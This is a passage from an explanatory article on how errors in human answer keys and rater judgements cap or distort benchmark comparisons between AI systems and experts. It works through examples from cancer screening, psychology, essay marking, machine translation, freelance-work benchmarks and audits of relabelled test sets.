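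These results don't show that REDMOD is a better diagnostician overall, because any reader can find more cancers by flagging more scans. A fair comparison also needs the false alarms of both sides. When the researchers tried REDMOD on 539 people from other hospitals who did not have the cancer, it correctly cleared 81.3% and wrongly flagged the rest, almost one in five. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Pancreatic Cancer* (2026) warns that test sets like this one contain far more cancers than doctors would meet in practice. If 1% of 10,000 people scanned had a cancer that doctors would later diagnose, REDMOD would correctly flag 73 people and wrongly flag about 1,850, or about 25 false alarms for every cancer it caught. The Mayo Clinic, which developed the program, is now running a study that follows high-risk patients and will count both false alarms and early detections.

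A program can lose marks in this way without being better than doctors. In *Deep learning-based automatic detection of pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma ≤ 2 cm*, a program and the radiologists' original reports each caught 96 of 100 small pancreatic cancers, but each missed a different four. If the radiologists' reports had been the answer key, the program would have matched them on only 92 of the 100, and four of its eight apparent mistakes would have been cancers that it found and the radiologists missed.

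### Only suspicious cases get a biopsy

Biopsies are an excellent reference for the people who have them, but doctors order them when something looks suspicious, usually to another doctor. A tester who treats everyone without a biopsy as healthy leaves out the cancers that doctors overlooked. This error, called verification bias, makes doctors seem more accurate than they are.

Suppose that 10,000 women have mammograms and that 100 of them have cancer. Doctors spot 70 of the cancers, and biopsies confirm them. A program that runs in the background spots 80, made up of 60 of the doctors' 70 and 20 of the 30 that they missed. During the next two years, 15 of the 30 missed cancers cause symptoms, including 10 of the 20 that the program had spotted. The two sides' sensitivity then depends on when the tester counts:

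| Cancers in the key | Number | Found by doctors | Found by the program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Those confirmed by the first biopsies | 70 | 70 (100%) | 60 (86%) |
| Those known after two years | 85 | 70 (82%) | 70 (82%) |
| All that were present | 100 | 70 (70%) | 80 (80%) |

If the tester relies on the first biopsies, the program's 20 extra detections count as false alarms, and it appears 14 points worse than the doctors although it is 10 points better. With two years of follow-up, the program and the doctors score the same. The program scores higher only if the tester somehow learns about every cancer.

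Verification bias may have affected the comparison in the lung screening trial described earlier, in which radiologists caught more of the cancers diagnosed within a year than a program did. A radiologist's suspicion could lead to the tests that produced the diagnosis. Nobody followed up on what the program flagged, because it analysed the images long afterwards. A cancer that the program flagged but the radiologists missed was counted only if it was diagnosed some other way within the year.

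Researchers can reduce the bias by having doctors review examinations that only the program flags. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* (2026) describes an earlier study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which a high score from the program alone was enough to send an examination to the doctors' joint discussion. But the doctors in such a discussion still decide whom to call back. In the German study, radiologists rejected 1,156 of the alerts they saw, and Eisemann and colleagues say that only two or three years of follow-up will show how many of those rejections were mistakes.

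A more sensitive scan can partly replace doctors' readings of the first scan as the reference. *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening* describes a trial in which a program chose women for magnetic resonance imaging, which finds breast cancers that mammograms miss. The second scan checks the program's alarms without requiring a radiologist to agree with them first. To count the cancers that the program missed, researchers would also have to scan some of the women it did not choose, preferably a random sample. Statistical corrections for an imperfect reference also exist, but they require assumptions about the people nobody checked.

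### How long to wait, and which cancers count

Follow-up needs a time limit, and any limit causes some errors. If researchers stop after six months, they will count a program's correct detection of a slow-growing cancer as a false alarm. If they wait five years, they will include cancers that began after the scan and count them as misses by both the program and the doctors. This also makes REDMOD's earliest detections hard to interpret. A diagnosis three years later shows that the program's warning came true, but not that there was already a cancer on the scan. The program may have responded to inflammation or some other condition that makes the cancer more likely.

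Some cancers would never have caused harm, and finding one is called overdiagnosis. A biopsy can't identify overdiagnosis, because the cells really are cancerous. In the German study, AI support added about one cancer per 1,000 women, and more than half of the increase was ductal carcinoma in situ, an early form confined to the milk ducts that does not always become invasive. The added detections all count as successes if the question is whether the woman has cancer, but some are mistakes if the question is whether her cancer needs treatment.

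The same doubt applies to part of MASAI's result. Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI support and 5.0 without. Adding the interval cancers brings the known totals to about 7.95 and 6.76. Since the trial assigned women at random, the two groups should have started with nearly the same number of cancers. Unless the difference is due to chance, the extra 1.2 per 1,000 must be cancers that will be found later in the group without AI support, or cancers that would never have caused symptoms.

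Those extra cancers alone also raise the measured sensitivity. If the AI group had had as many interval cancers as the other group, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%, compared with 74% in the other group. Two findings suggest that much of the gain is real. Gommers and colleagues found higher sensitivity for invasive cancers but not for cancers in situ, and *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening* notes that most of the additional cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes, which it takes as a sign of real benefit. The next rounds of screening should help settle the question, because cancers found early in one group ought to turn up later in the other.

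### Asking the patient

Patients with some conditions, such as osteoarthritis of the knee, can report pain that neither a scan nor a biopsy can show. Radiologists grade the severity of knee osteoarthritis from X-rays, but some people with mild damage are in severe pain and others with severe damage feel very little. American researchers therefore trained a neural network to predict how much pain patients reported instead of the radiologist's grade. They trained it on 25,049 X-rays from 2,877 patients and tested it on 1,295 other patients.

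The network's predictions accounted for 16% of the variation in pain, compared with 10% for the radiologists' grades. The difference was larger for a long-standing puzzle. Black patients in the study reported considerably more pain than others, by 10.6 points on the scale the researchers used. When the researchers compared patients with the same radiologist's grade, a gap of 9.7 points remained, which seemed to suggest that the cause lay mostly outside the knee. When they compared patients with the same score from the network, the gap was 6.1 points. The X-rays apparently contained signs related to pain that the standard grades leave out. (Doctors developed those grades decades ago by studying white British patients.)

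If the radiologists' grades had been the reference, the network would have been scored lower for using those signs. It would still be unfair to say that the network beat the radiologists at their own job, because they were grading visible damage on a fixed scale, while it had learned from thousands of pain reports. Pain also depends on stress, sleep and other things X-rays can't show, so even a perfect reader of knees would predict it poorly. The researchers couldn't determine which features of the knee the network used. Their result is good evidence that the standard grades are incomplete, but weaker evidence about whether the network is right in any particular patient.

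### Published diagnoses as the key

Microsoft has tested an AI system, MAI-DxO, on whole cases instead of single images. The system imitates a panel of doctors who question a patient, order tests and settle on a diagnosis. Microsoft AI's *The Path to Medical Superintelligence* describes the original test, which used 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Another AI model held each case record and revealed a finding only when the system or a doctor asked for it. Microsoft published results in the journal *Science* in October 2026. The company's *Building Medical Superintelligence* reports that the system was right on 83% of the very hard cases, while general physicians with reference materials were right on 36%.

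The answer key was the published diagnosis, so the meaning of these figures depends on how the doctors confirmed each diagnosis. The journal's cases come from clinicopathological conferences, where an expert traditionally reasons through a case without knowing the answer and a pathologist then presents the biopsy, autopsy or laboratory result that settled it. When such a result settled the case, the key doesn't depend on the skill of the doctors who first saw the patient, so if a system were far better than they were, the score would show it. The key is weaker when the final diagnosis rested on the doctors' judgement or on the patient's improvement after treatment.

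The case selection resembles verification bias. Journals are unlikely to publish a diagnostic puzzle that nobody solved, so the test provides little information about patients whose doctors never identified their illness, who are the patients a superhuman diagnostician would help most.

On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%. The source of the answer key needs even closer attention here, because emergency doctors often diagnose patients without a biopsy or another conclusive test. When they do, the answer key may be only the treating doctor's opinion.

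## What happens when experts rate work instead of labelling it?

Experts often rate work instead of labelling it, as when an examiner marks an essay out of ten or a translator decides which of two versions is better. A rating can record that one piece of work is slightly better than another, which a right-or-wrong label can't. But whether a machine gets credit for outperforming the raters still depends on which comparison the tester makes.

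### The formula that beat the clinicians it copied

Psychologists argued about this long before modern AI. Paul Meehl's 1954 book on clinical and statistical prediction compared clinicians' informal judgment with formulas fitted to known outcomes, and the formulas did at least as well in every study. Meehl had credited one study to the clinicians, but its statistics were inflated and it should have counted as a tie. Fitting such a formula requires known outcomes, which are often unavailable. In *Man Versus Model of Man*, Goldberg (1970) asked whether a formula fitted only to clinicians' own ratings could beat the clinicians.

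The data covered 861 psychiatric patients from seven hospitals and clinics. Each patient had a recorded diagnosis of either psychosis or neurosis and had taken the MMPI, a personality questionnaire that gives a profile of scores. Meehl had asked 29 clinical psychologists to rate every profile on an 11-step scale from least to most psychotic. For each psychologist, Goldberg calculated the weighted sum of 11 MMPI scores that came closest to that psychologist's ratings. He did not use the diagnoses to choose the weights.

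The typical psychologist's ratings had a correlation of 0.28 with the diagnoses, and the typical formula's predictions had one of 0.31. Both are poor and the difference is small, but 25 of the 29 psychologists were less accurate than the formula fitted to their own ratings. When Goldberg fitted the formulas to a tenth of the patients and tested them on the rest, the formulas were still more accurate in 72% of the comparisons.

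An equation from earlier research explains how a copy can beat the original:

clinician's accuracy = G × B × S + C × √(1 − B²) × √(1 − S²)

formula's accuracy = G × B

S is the correlation between a clinician's ratings and the formula fitted to them, which averaged 0.77. B is the accuracy of the best possible formula of this kind, fitted to the diagnoses themselves, which was 0.46. G, the correlation between those two formulas, was 0.68. C measures whether clinicians depart from their formulas for patients who really are exceptions, and it was only 0.08.

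Replacing the clinician with the formula gains about 0.07 by removing the factor S and loses about 0.05 by dropping the second term. The clinicians' departures from their own rules therefore contained some insight, but they lost more through inconsistency than they gained from that insight. Goldberg attributes the inconsistency to such things as boredom, fatigue and illness.

Now suppose nobody had recorded the diagnoses, and a tester had to grade everything by its agreement with a typical clinician's ratings:

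| | Correlation with the clinician's ratings | Correlation with the diagnoses |
|---|---|---|
| The clinician | 1.00 | 0.28 |
| Formula fitted to the clinician | 0.77 | 0.31 |
| Formula fitted to the diagnoses | 0.52 | 0.46 |

(The 0.52 is G multiplied by S; the other figures are Goldberg's.) Ranking the three by agreement with the clinician exactly reverses their order of accuracy. More data wouldn't change this, because the second formula is by construction the weighted sum that agrees best with the clinician, so a formula with better weights must agree less.

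The diagnoses were also human judgments, although the staff who recorded them presumably knew more about the patients than their test scores. Goldberg marks only three of the seven samples as "uncontaminated", which probably means that the staff there had not used the MMPI to diagnose patients. In the largest of those three, which had 181 patients, the psychologists scored 0.20 and their formulas scored 0.13. The formulas did better than the psychologists in the other two.

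An older experiment that Goldberg describes avoids this doubt, because the experimenters invented the right answers. Yntema and Torgerson taught people a complicated rule about combinations of size, shape and colour. By the end of training, one person's answers correlated at 0.84 with the rule. A simple weighted formula fitted to those answers reached 0.89, even though the rule was not a weighted sum.

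Averaging the ratings of all 29 psychologists raised their accuracy to 0.35, and fitting a formula to the average lowered it slightly, to 0.33. Averaging had already removed most of the random error, so the formula had little left to improve. Neither method removes mistakes that the psychologists share. Goldberg quotes Cronbach and Gleser's warning that a formula that simulates judges will reproduce any misconceptions they share about what the information means.

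*The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* presents evidence that even formulas that weight every score equally predict numerical outcomes better than clinical intuition does. This suggests that much of a formula's advantage comes from applying the same rule every time, and that the rule needn't be especially sophisticated.

### Essay marks

Programs that mark essays are in much the same position as Goldberg's formulas. Developers usually fit these programs to human marks, then compare how closely program and human markers agree with how closely two human markers agree. A program that agrees with people more closely than they agree with each other has not necessarily surpassed them.

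Rater noise alone would produce this result. Suppose markers' errors are random and their marks have a reliability of r, so two markers correlate at r. If a program's scores correlate with true quality at m, they correlate with one marker's at m√r, by the same reasoning as the square-root limit. The program therefore agrees with a marker more closely than another marker does whenever m is greater than √r, which is how well one marker tracks quality. With a reliability of 0.64, √r is 0.80. A program that tracks quality at 0.90 would then agree with a marker at 0.72, while two markers agree at 0.64. Tracking quality better than one marker is a modest achievement for a program, since it doesn't get tired and gives the same essay the same mark every time.

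It would still be a real win over a single marker if the errors were random. The objection is that markers and programs may respond to the same wrong cues. Take the examiners from the earlier example, whose marks depend 50% on quality, 14% on length and 36% on noise, and who agree with one another at 0.64. Now add a crude program that gets three quarters of the variation in its scores from length and one quarter from quality. A program could easily end up like this, since counting words is much easier than following an argument. Its correlation with an examiner is

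√0.25 × √0.50 + √0.75 × √0.14 ≈ 0.68

The program agrees with the examiners better than they agree with each other, but its correlation with quality is only 0.50, compared with 0.71 for a single examiner. Using the average mark of a very large panel as the key wouldn't reveal this problem either, because the program would correlate with that average at about 0.85 and a single examiner at 0.80. A school that adopted the program on this evidence would be replacing its examiners with something considerably worse, and students who found out how it worked would write longer essays.

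### A translation that may have lost marks for being different

A further complication in translation is that raters sometimes judge one translation by comparing it with another. WMT is an annual machine translation conference that ranks competing systems. Its 2019 results led to claims that machines had equalled human translators from German to English and from English to Russian, and that a Facebook system had surpassed them from English to German. *Reassessing Claims of Human Parity and Super-Human Performance in Machine Translation* (Toral, 2020) retested all three claims.

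In the German-to-English evaluation, WMT's raters scored each translation by comparing it with a human reference translation, so they didn't need to know German. The competing human translation was by a different translator. Two good translations of a sentence can differ a lot, and a rater who can judge only by the reference may mistake a difference for an error.

Toral compared the three texts using BLEU, a score based on how many words and short phrases two texts share. The machine translation scored 35.9 against the reference, which was also a human translation, and 26.5 against the competing human translation. The two human translations scored only 21.9 against each other, so the competing one was the least similar to the other texts.

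Toral then asked two translators and one person who was not a translator, but had advanced German, to rank all three versions of 317 sentences. They could see the original German and the rest of each document, and nothing told them which version had been the reference. The table gives the percentage of sentences for which each evaluator preferred each version, leaving out ties:

| Versions compared | First translator | Second translator | Non-translator |
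|---|---|---|---|
| Second human translation v. machine | 46 v. 34 | 57 v. 35 | 19 v. 66 |
| Reference v. machine | 39 v. 40 | 42 v. 46 | 22 v. 59 |
| Second human translation v. reference | 49 v. 35 | 56 v. 37 | 30 v. 40 |

Both translators thought the second human translation was better than the reference WMT had graded it against. The same problem arises when people grade a superhuman machine against a human answer key.

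Toral concludes that bias towards the reference seems to have played a role in the claim of parity. But the WMT raters' lack of expertise might have produced the result by itself. They were online workers and machine translation researchers rather than translators, and the table shows that the non-translator strongly preferred the machine even without a reference. The experiment had two translators and one non-translator, so it can't separate the two explanations. Earlier studies of reference bias had reached conflicting results.

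The other two claims came from evaluations without a reference. For English to Russian, both translators and non-translators preferred the human translation, so the claim of parity failed. For English to German, neither group had a statistically significant preference, which rules out the claim that the machine was better than the human translator but not that it was equally good.

### Programs that outrank human raters

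Researchers also build programs, called metrics, that rate translations. They usually test a metric by checking how closely its ratings match those of human experts. In *Has Machine Translation Evaluation Achieved Human Parity?*, Proietti, Perrella and Navigli (2025) gave the same test to people.

Proietti and colleagues used seven sets of translations, covering four language directions, that several groups of people had rated between 2020 and 2024. They treated the ratings of one group of experienced annotators, who used a detailed and expensive method called MQM, as the correct answers, and scored the other groups and the metrics against them. They kept only the passages for which no rater belonged to more than one group, so that nobody's ratings were compared with their own.

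For the 2023 translations from Chinese to English, the test covered 687 passages and 15 translation systems. These are some of the results:

| Who or what gave the ratings | Accuracy in ranking systems | Accuracy in ranking translations of the same passage |
|---|---|---|
| Second MQM group | 95.2% | 52.9% |
| Third MQM group | 95.5% | 51.7% |
| People using a different rating method | 86.3% | 39.4% |
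| GEMBA-MQM, a metric | 93.2% | 52.8% |
| XCOMET-Ensemble, a metric | 91.2% | 54.6% |

"Accuracy" here means agreement with the first MQM group's ratings. The two other groups of people who used MQM agreed most closely with those ratings on which systems translate best, though GEMBA-MQM was statistically tied with them. On which translation of a passage is better, XCOMET-Ensemble agreed with the ratings more closely than either of those groups did. Results were similar in other years, and people using MQM consistently ranked at the top only in 2020.

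Proietti and colleagues give several reasons not to call this parity. The finer measure seems to favour metrics, which can give any score on a continuous scale, over people, who choose from a limited number of scores. Some of the human ratings may also be poor. On the 2023 translations from English to German, most of the human groups were statistically no better at ranking systems than surface-level metrics such as BLEU, but that comparison used only 145 passages.

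The translations may also have been too easy to tell apart by style. One metric in the study, which assesses only fluency, matched a group of human raters at ranking systems and did better than them at ranking translations of the same passage. Such a metric can't detect a fluent mistranslation. If it does as well as people, either the translations differed mainly in fluency or the people who wrote the answer key paid attention mainly to fluency.

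The most serious doubt is whether a metric that outranks a group of experts is a better judge of translation or has come closer to the tastes of the people who wrote the key. In 2024, Finkelstein and colleagues achieved exceptionally high agreement by explicitly fitting a metric to the raters. Proietti and colleagues' findings held when they repeated their analysis with other groups as the key, so the metrics' success does not depend on one group, though it could still depend on habits that raters share.

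To make the comparison more informative, Proietti and colleagues suggest harder passages, better annotations and more raters for each translation.

### Letting the machine beat the human sample

If judges compare a machine's work side by side with a person's, they can rate a better machine above the person. They treat the person's work as another attempt at the task instead of the answer key, so the machine isn't penalized just for doing the task differently.

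In OpenAI's GDPval, expert judges see a professional's version and a model's version of the same task and say which they prefer. The tasks come from 44 occupations in nine large sectors of the American economy, and professionals with an average of 14 years' experience based them on their own work. In the first results, from 2025, Claude Opus 4.1 won or tied 47.6% of the time and GPT-5 38.8%. TechRadar's *Claude just beat GPT-5, Gemini, and Grok in real-world job tasks* wrongly presents these figures as wins alone. In later results, the top model won or tied about 74% of the time. According to an October 2026 article by the news site EconoTimes, OpenAI gave no GDPval figure for GPT-6 Astra.

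Counting ties together with wins inflates a performer's score. If two performers are equally good and judges call 30% of the comparisons ties, each wins 35% and scores 65% on "wins and ties". A score above 50% therefore doesn't show that a machine is ahead. A model that scores 74% lost 26% of its comparisons, so it won more than it lost only if fewer than 48% were ties. That seems likely, but the combined score doesn't establish it.

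*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 whole freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and game development, most of them past work bought from freelancers. Each project includes the client's brief, any files the freelancer needed and the finished work. Half of the projects took the freelancer more than 11.5 hours, and the average was 28.9 hours.

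Three evaluators compare the machine's work with the freelancer's as a reasonable client would, and decide by majority vote. They can judge the machine's work to be worse and something the client would reject, as good, or better. The main score, called the automation rate, is the share of projects in which the machine's work is judged at least as good as the freelancer's.

The best system scored 2.5% when the index came out in October 2025. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and in November 2026 Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. These scores are lower than those on GDPval partly because the tasks differ. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing kinds of work that many professions share, such as writing and web search, whereas their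 index requires a complete project.

It is hard to say how far 41.3% is from human performance, because a second freelancer wouldn't score 100% either. Suppose two freelancers are equally good and judges call a fifth of their comparisons ties. Each would win 40% and tie 20%, for an automation rate of 60%. Testers could find a second freelancer's actual rate by commissioning the same projects twice and judging the second version against the first in the same way.

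A machine also wouldn't have to be superhuman to score 100%. It would only have to do as well as one freelancer on each project, since the automation rate counts "as good" and "better" equally. Mazeika and colleagues therefore also calculate an Elo rating, as used in Go, from comparisons between machines. They set the human level at 1,000, which a machine could exceed. In the first round, the best system scored 509.

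As with human baselines, the choice of opponent matters. The freelancers were experienced, averaging 2,341 hours of paid work on the platform Upwork, but each project contains one person's work for one client at one price. Beating that work doesn't show that a machine could beat the best person in the field, or a firm with more time.

Success in these comparisons also may not carry over to a particular employer. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

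### Judges who cannot see the difference

Side-by-side judging still relies on people, but they have to recognise better work instead of producing it, which is often easier. A client who can't draw can usually tell that a floor plan doesn't match the sketch. But judges can't give credit for an advantage they can't see, so they vote on some other basis.

Suppose that a machine's work is really better than the human's on a share b of projects, and that judges can see which is better on a share d, regardless of who did the better work. On the rest, they choose the machine's work with probability q. If there are no ties, the machine's win rate is

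w = d × b + (1 − d) × q

Let d be one half. Suppose one machine's work is better on 90% of projects, and judges choose it half the time when they can't tell which work is better. It wins 70% of comparisons. Another machine's work is better on only 60% of projects but always looks more polished, so judges choose it whenever they can't tell. It wins 80%. A third machine's work is better on every project but always looks plainer than the human sample, so judges never choose it when they can't tell. It wins 50%. Length or a confident tone could have the same effect as polish.

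Toral's experiment is some evidence that this happens with real judges. The non-translator had advanced German and saw the same sentences as the translators, but preferred the machine translation to the second human translation by 66% to 19%, while both translators preferred the human one. Toral also cites earlier research in which online workers were more accepting of subtle translation errors than professionals. If the translators are right, adding more raters like the non-translator would have made the wrong result look more certain.

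A bathroom design in the Remote Labor Index shows how polish can hide a failure. The brief asked for realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom. GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture from an image generator, along with a crude, malformed 3D model that could not have produced it. A judge could discover this only by opening the 3D file and inspecting the shapes in it.

Automated judges seem especially vulnerable. The Center for AI Safety built one that opens and inspects the files, and adjusted it until its approval rate on earlier models matched that of human evaluators. It then approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.3% for the human evaluators, and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.3%. It still put the models in nearly the right order. The center attributes the overestimates to the judge's weak computer skills. The systems it grades have the same weakness, so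 they and the judge can overlook the same defect.

Human evaluators have had a fairly easy job so far, because many of the machines' failures were so obvious that rejecting them didn't require more skill than the machine had. In the first round, almost 18% of the deliverables had corrupted files and 36% were incomplete. One kind of failure was a video that lasted eight seconds instead of eight minutes.

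We can't infer much from the evaluators' agreement about how well they would judge better work. They agreed 94.4% of the time in the first round, but almost every project failed, and two evaluators who each approved a random 3% of the projects would agree on about 94% of them. When evaluators compared two machines' work and could choose either one or a tie, they agreed only 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, though they rarely chose opposite sides.

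Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the automation rate to fall as the machines' work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and giving them more time. Evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each judgment of work that had taken a freelancer 28.9 hours on average.

The researchers also rechecked all the machine work that evaluators had approved, to catch false successes. This is sensible while machines are mostly worse than freelancers, but it would not catch the opposite mistake, where evaluators reject work because they don't understand why it is better.

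## Can better human labels raise the cap?

Each correction to a mistake in the answer key raises the cap. Having experts recheck a whole key is expensive, though, and most of it is usually right already, so researchers use models to find the items worth rechecking. They run several models on the test and send the items where the models' answers differ from the key to experts, who judge them without knowing which answer is the key's. Where the experts disagree with the key, the researchers change it.

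### One repair from start to finish

*English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026* (Philippov, Salman and colleagues, 2026) describes such a repair in unusual detail. In the test, a system picks the meaning a word has in a particular sentence from the senses in WordNet, a large electronic dictionary. Other researchers had already corrected the answer key in 2022, leaving 4,917 items. Eight variants of OpenAI's GPT-5.5 answered them all, and on 363 items at least six of the eight gave answers that differed from the key. Three professional lexicographers reviewed those items separately. If at least two chose the same sense, it became the answer; otherwise, the researchers dropped the item.

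The review changed 211 answers, upheld 96 and removed 56 items. One changed answer was for a sentence about talks during "the past week". In the old key, "week" meant seven days starting on a Sunday, but all three lexicographers chose the sense of any seven consecutive days.

If all 211 corrections are right, a perfect system could have scored only 95.7% against the old key on the 4,861 items that remain. Philippov and colleagues call the repaired test lexEN, and they graded the same predictions against three successive keys:

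| System | Original key | 2022 key | lexEN |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 85.4% | 91.8% | 95.6% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 85.6% | 91.9% | 95.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 85.2% | 92.1% | 94.9% |
| ConSeC, a specialised system | 81.8% | 84.2% | 84.9% |
| SANDWiCH, a specialised system | 86.6% | 86.1% | 85.2% |

SANDWiCH had the highest score against the original key but ended up about ten points behind the leaders. We would expect this if it shared many of the original key's mistakes, as system B did in the earlier example.

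The selection of items also favoured GPT-5.5, because the lexicographers could change an answer only where most GPT-5.5 variants had disagreed with it. The corrections turned 190 of GPT-5.5's wrong answers into right ones and only five of its right answers into wrong ones. Claude Fable 5, which came out after the items were flagged, did nearly as well, gaining 177 right answers and losing 17. So the corrections don't just reflect GPT-5.5's preferences, though they could reflect preferences that the leading models share.

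The lexicographers also saw some hints during their review. The screen did not identify the old answer, but it highlighted senses marked as plausible in the old key or by an automated system. The instructions told them not to treat a highlight as a hint, but the highlights may still have influenced them. *Object Detection Benchmarks are Incomplete* (Penquitt, Klees and colleagues, 2026) compared labels that people gave with and without a suggested answer. On some datasets, people chose the suggested answer more often when they could see it.

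Even experts found many of the 363 items hard. Philippov and colleagues measured their agreement with Fleiss' kappa:

κ = (P − P<sub>chance</sub>)/(1 − P<sub>chance</sub>)

P is how often two reviewers agree, averaged over all pairs, and P<sub>chance</sub> is how often they would agree by luck. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more than chance. On average, two lexicographers agreed about 54% of the time, with chance accounting for less than two percentage points of that, and kappa was 0.537. All three agreed on only 35.5% of the items. By Xu and colleagues' approximate limit, a lexicographer's average accuracy on these items could be no higher than √0.54, or about 74%. A majority vote should be more accurate, but only two of the three lexicographers voted for 183 of the 307 answers that survived the review.

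Some of the disagreement comes from WordNet's very fine distinctions. When Philippov and colleagues merged closely related senses, kappa rose to 0.740 and the three leading models scored almost 99%. Merging answers at random also raises agreement, but by less than half as much. A coarser question therefore has a higher cap, but it no longer tests the fine distinctions, where a system might have been better than the lexicographers.

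### Retraining older systems on corrected labels

Philippov and colleagues also tested the models' corrections without relying on the lexicographers. They had GPT-5.5 relabel SemCor, a collection of 226,036 words in context that most of the specialised systems are trained on. GPT-5.5's labels differed from the human ones for 21% of the words. The researchers then retrained three older systems on the new labels and changed nothing else.

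The three systems gained between 2.4 and 3.4 points against the original human key, which the relabelling had not changed, and between 5.3 and 6.2 against the 2022 key. This is good evidence that the new labels were better on the whole, because any habits shared by the people who labelled SemCor and the people who labelled the test should have favoured the old training labels. However, not every change was an improvement. The retrained systems did much better on words used in one of their less common senses but slightly worse on words used in the sense that WordNet lists first.

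The lead authors work for Glite, a company that is building a dictionary for language learners and needs to label word meanings cheaply at scale. The paper uses Glite's own merged senses and introduces a Glite model trained on the relabelled data. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the merging with three public schemes, and they published each lexicographer's choices so that others can check them.

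### What other audits have found

Audits of other tests have often found many more mistakes. *SALUS* (Zhou, Colaco and colleagues, 2026) examined BIRD and Spider, two tests in which a system turns an English question into a database query. Language models from different developers wrote their own queries, and a program combined several clues, such as whether the results matched those of the answer key's query. The researchers estimate that about 37% of BIRD's answers and 27% of Spider's are faulty. They also checked 200 random BIRD tasks by hand and found faults in 68 (34%). They count ambiguous questions and inconsistent data as faults, as well as wrong queries. Other audits of these tests report fault rates from 7% to over 50%, partly because they define faults differently.

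If 34% of the answers are wrong, a perfect system should score about 66%, yet the leading systems score above 80% on BIRD. The audit covered the public questions and the leaderboard may use hidden ones, so the two figures are not strictly comparable, but Zhou and colleagues suspect that the hidden questions have similar faults. If they do, the leading systems match a faulty answer on at least 14 of every 100 tasks. A faulty query sometimes returns the right result by luck, but in the remaining matches the system would be making the same error as the answer key.

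BIRD's team had experts revise the answers in November 2025, but 47 of the 68 faults remained. If the revision introduced no new mistakes, it raised the cap from about 66% to about 76%.

Penquitt and colleagues measured what was left after a repair, which few audits do. They studied four tests in which a system must find every object in a photograph. Instead of having models flag suspicious photographs, they had online workers search for missing objects in three rounds, and at least 11 people then classified each object. Experts checked 600 random photographs per test, or all 500 in the case of Cityscapes, for objects that the old and new keys had missed:

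| Test | Missing from the old key | Missing from the new key |
|---|---|---|
| KITTI | 41.5% | 11.6% |
| Pascal VOC | 18.6% | 9.3% |
| COCO | 13.1% | 6.1% |
| Cityscapes | 11.1% | 3.8% |

KITTI's first figure is so high partly because its makers deliberately left some regions unlabelled. The repair at least halved the omissions on every test, but a single expert could still find objects that all those workers had missed.

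Test makers often keep a test difficult by keeping only the items that current models get wrong. This also concentrates labelling mistakes, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong when the label is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect on ImageNet, a test of 50,000 photographs that two teams have relabelled. By one team's labels, 11.1% of the original labels are wrong. Of the 1,892 photographs that all 66 classifiers in the study got wrong, about 61% have a wrong label, so a perfect system would score no more than about 39% on them. Only 11% of the 1,892 were correctly labelled pictures of a single object, which are the hard items a test maker wants. These figures depend on which team's labels are used, because the two teams agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of the photographs.

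Humanity's Last Exam, a set of 2,500 very difficult questions written by experts, went through this kind of selection, since its makers kept questions that the leading models of the time had failed. Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *HLE-Verified*, checked it with outside experts, repeated attempts by several models, and a final decision by their own experts. They accepted 668 questions as they stood, revised 1,143 and could not settle the remaining 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average after the revision, and 30 to 40 points higher on questions whose wording or answer had been wrong. Part of the rise may come from using models' answers as evidence about what the key should be. (The researchers work at Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models.)

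Before publication, paid experts checked GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, for mistakes by answering each other's questions. According to a post by one of GPQA's creators on a site hosted by NYU, these experts matched the writer's answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the mismatches, the expert's own comments revealed that the expert had made a mistake. Counting those as matches raises the figure to 74%. The most widely used part of GPQA keeps only questions that both checking experts answered correctly, or that one answered correctly while the other made a clear mistake. The post estimates that between 74% and 100% of the questions in that part are sound.

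The post suggests using expert agreement as the ceiling on a model's score, and attributes gains beyond it to predicting the question writers' mistakes. A ceiling of 74% is probably too low for the full set of questions, as limits based on human agreement tend to be, but gains above the true cap do come from predicting those mistakes. Even this much checking cost about $120,000, with experts paid almost $100 an hour.

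### The mistakes that nobody disputes

When models choose what to recheck, they can't draw attention to the mistakes they share with the key. Suppose that 50 of a key's 1,000 answers are wrong. Models dispute 40 of them and none of the correct answers, and experts put all 40 right. The models give the same wrong answer as the key on the other 10, so nobody looks at those. Compare a perfect system with a model whose only mistakes are those 10:

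| | Before the repair | After the repair |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers in the key | 50 | 10 |
| Score of the perfect system | 95% | 99% |
| Score of the model | 96% | 100% |
| Share of the key's mistakes that the model repeats | 20% | 100% |

The repair raises the cap by four points, but the model still scores one point more than the perfect system. The mistakes left in the key are also more misleading. Before the repair, the model is right on 40 of the 50 items where the key is wrong, so it easily meets Xu and colleagues' condition for certifying a machine. After the repair, the model gives the same wrong answer as the key on every item where the key is still wrong.

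Models make many of the same choices. On lexEN's hard items, kappa was 0.79 between two leading models and 0.55 between a model and a lexicographer. In a sentence about "a 180-page negotiation text", for example, the old key and all three leading models took "negotiation" to mean a discussion, while all three lexicographers took it to mean the business of negotiating. The lexicographers saw the item only because most of the GPT-5.5 variants in the flagging stage had disputed the old answer.

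Testers can detect shared errors by mixing a random control sample of undisputed items with the disputed ones, so that the experts don't know which are which. In the example, 10 of the 960 undisputed answers are wrong. A sample of 100 would miss all 10 about a third of the time, while a sample of 250 would include at least one about 95% of the time. If the experts find three mistakes in a sample of 300, the testers can estimate that about 1% of the undisputed answers are wrong.

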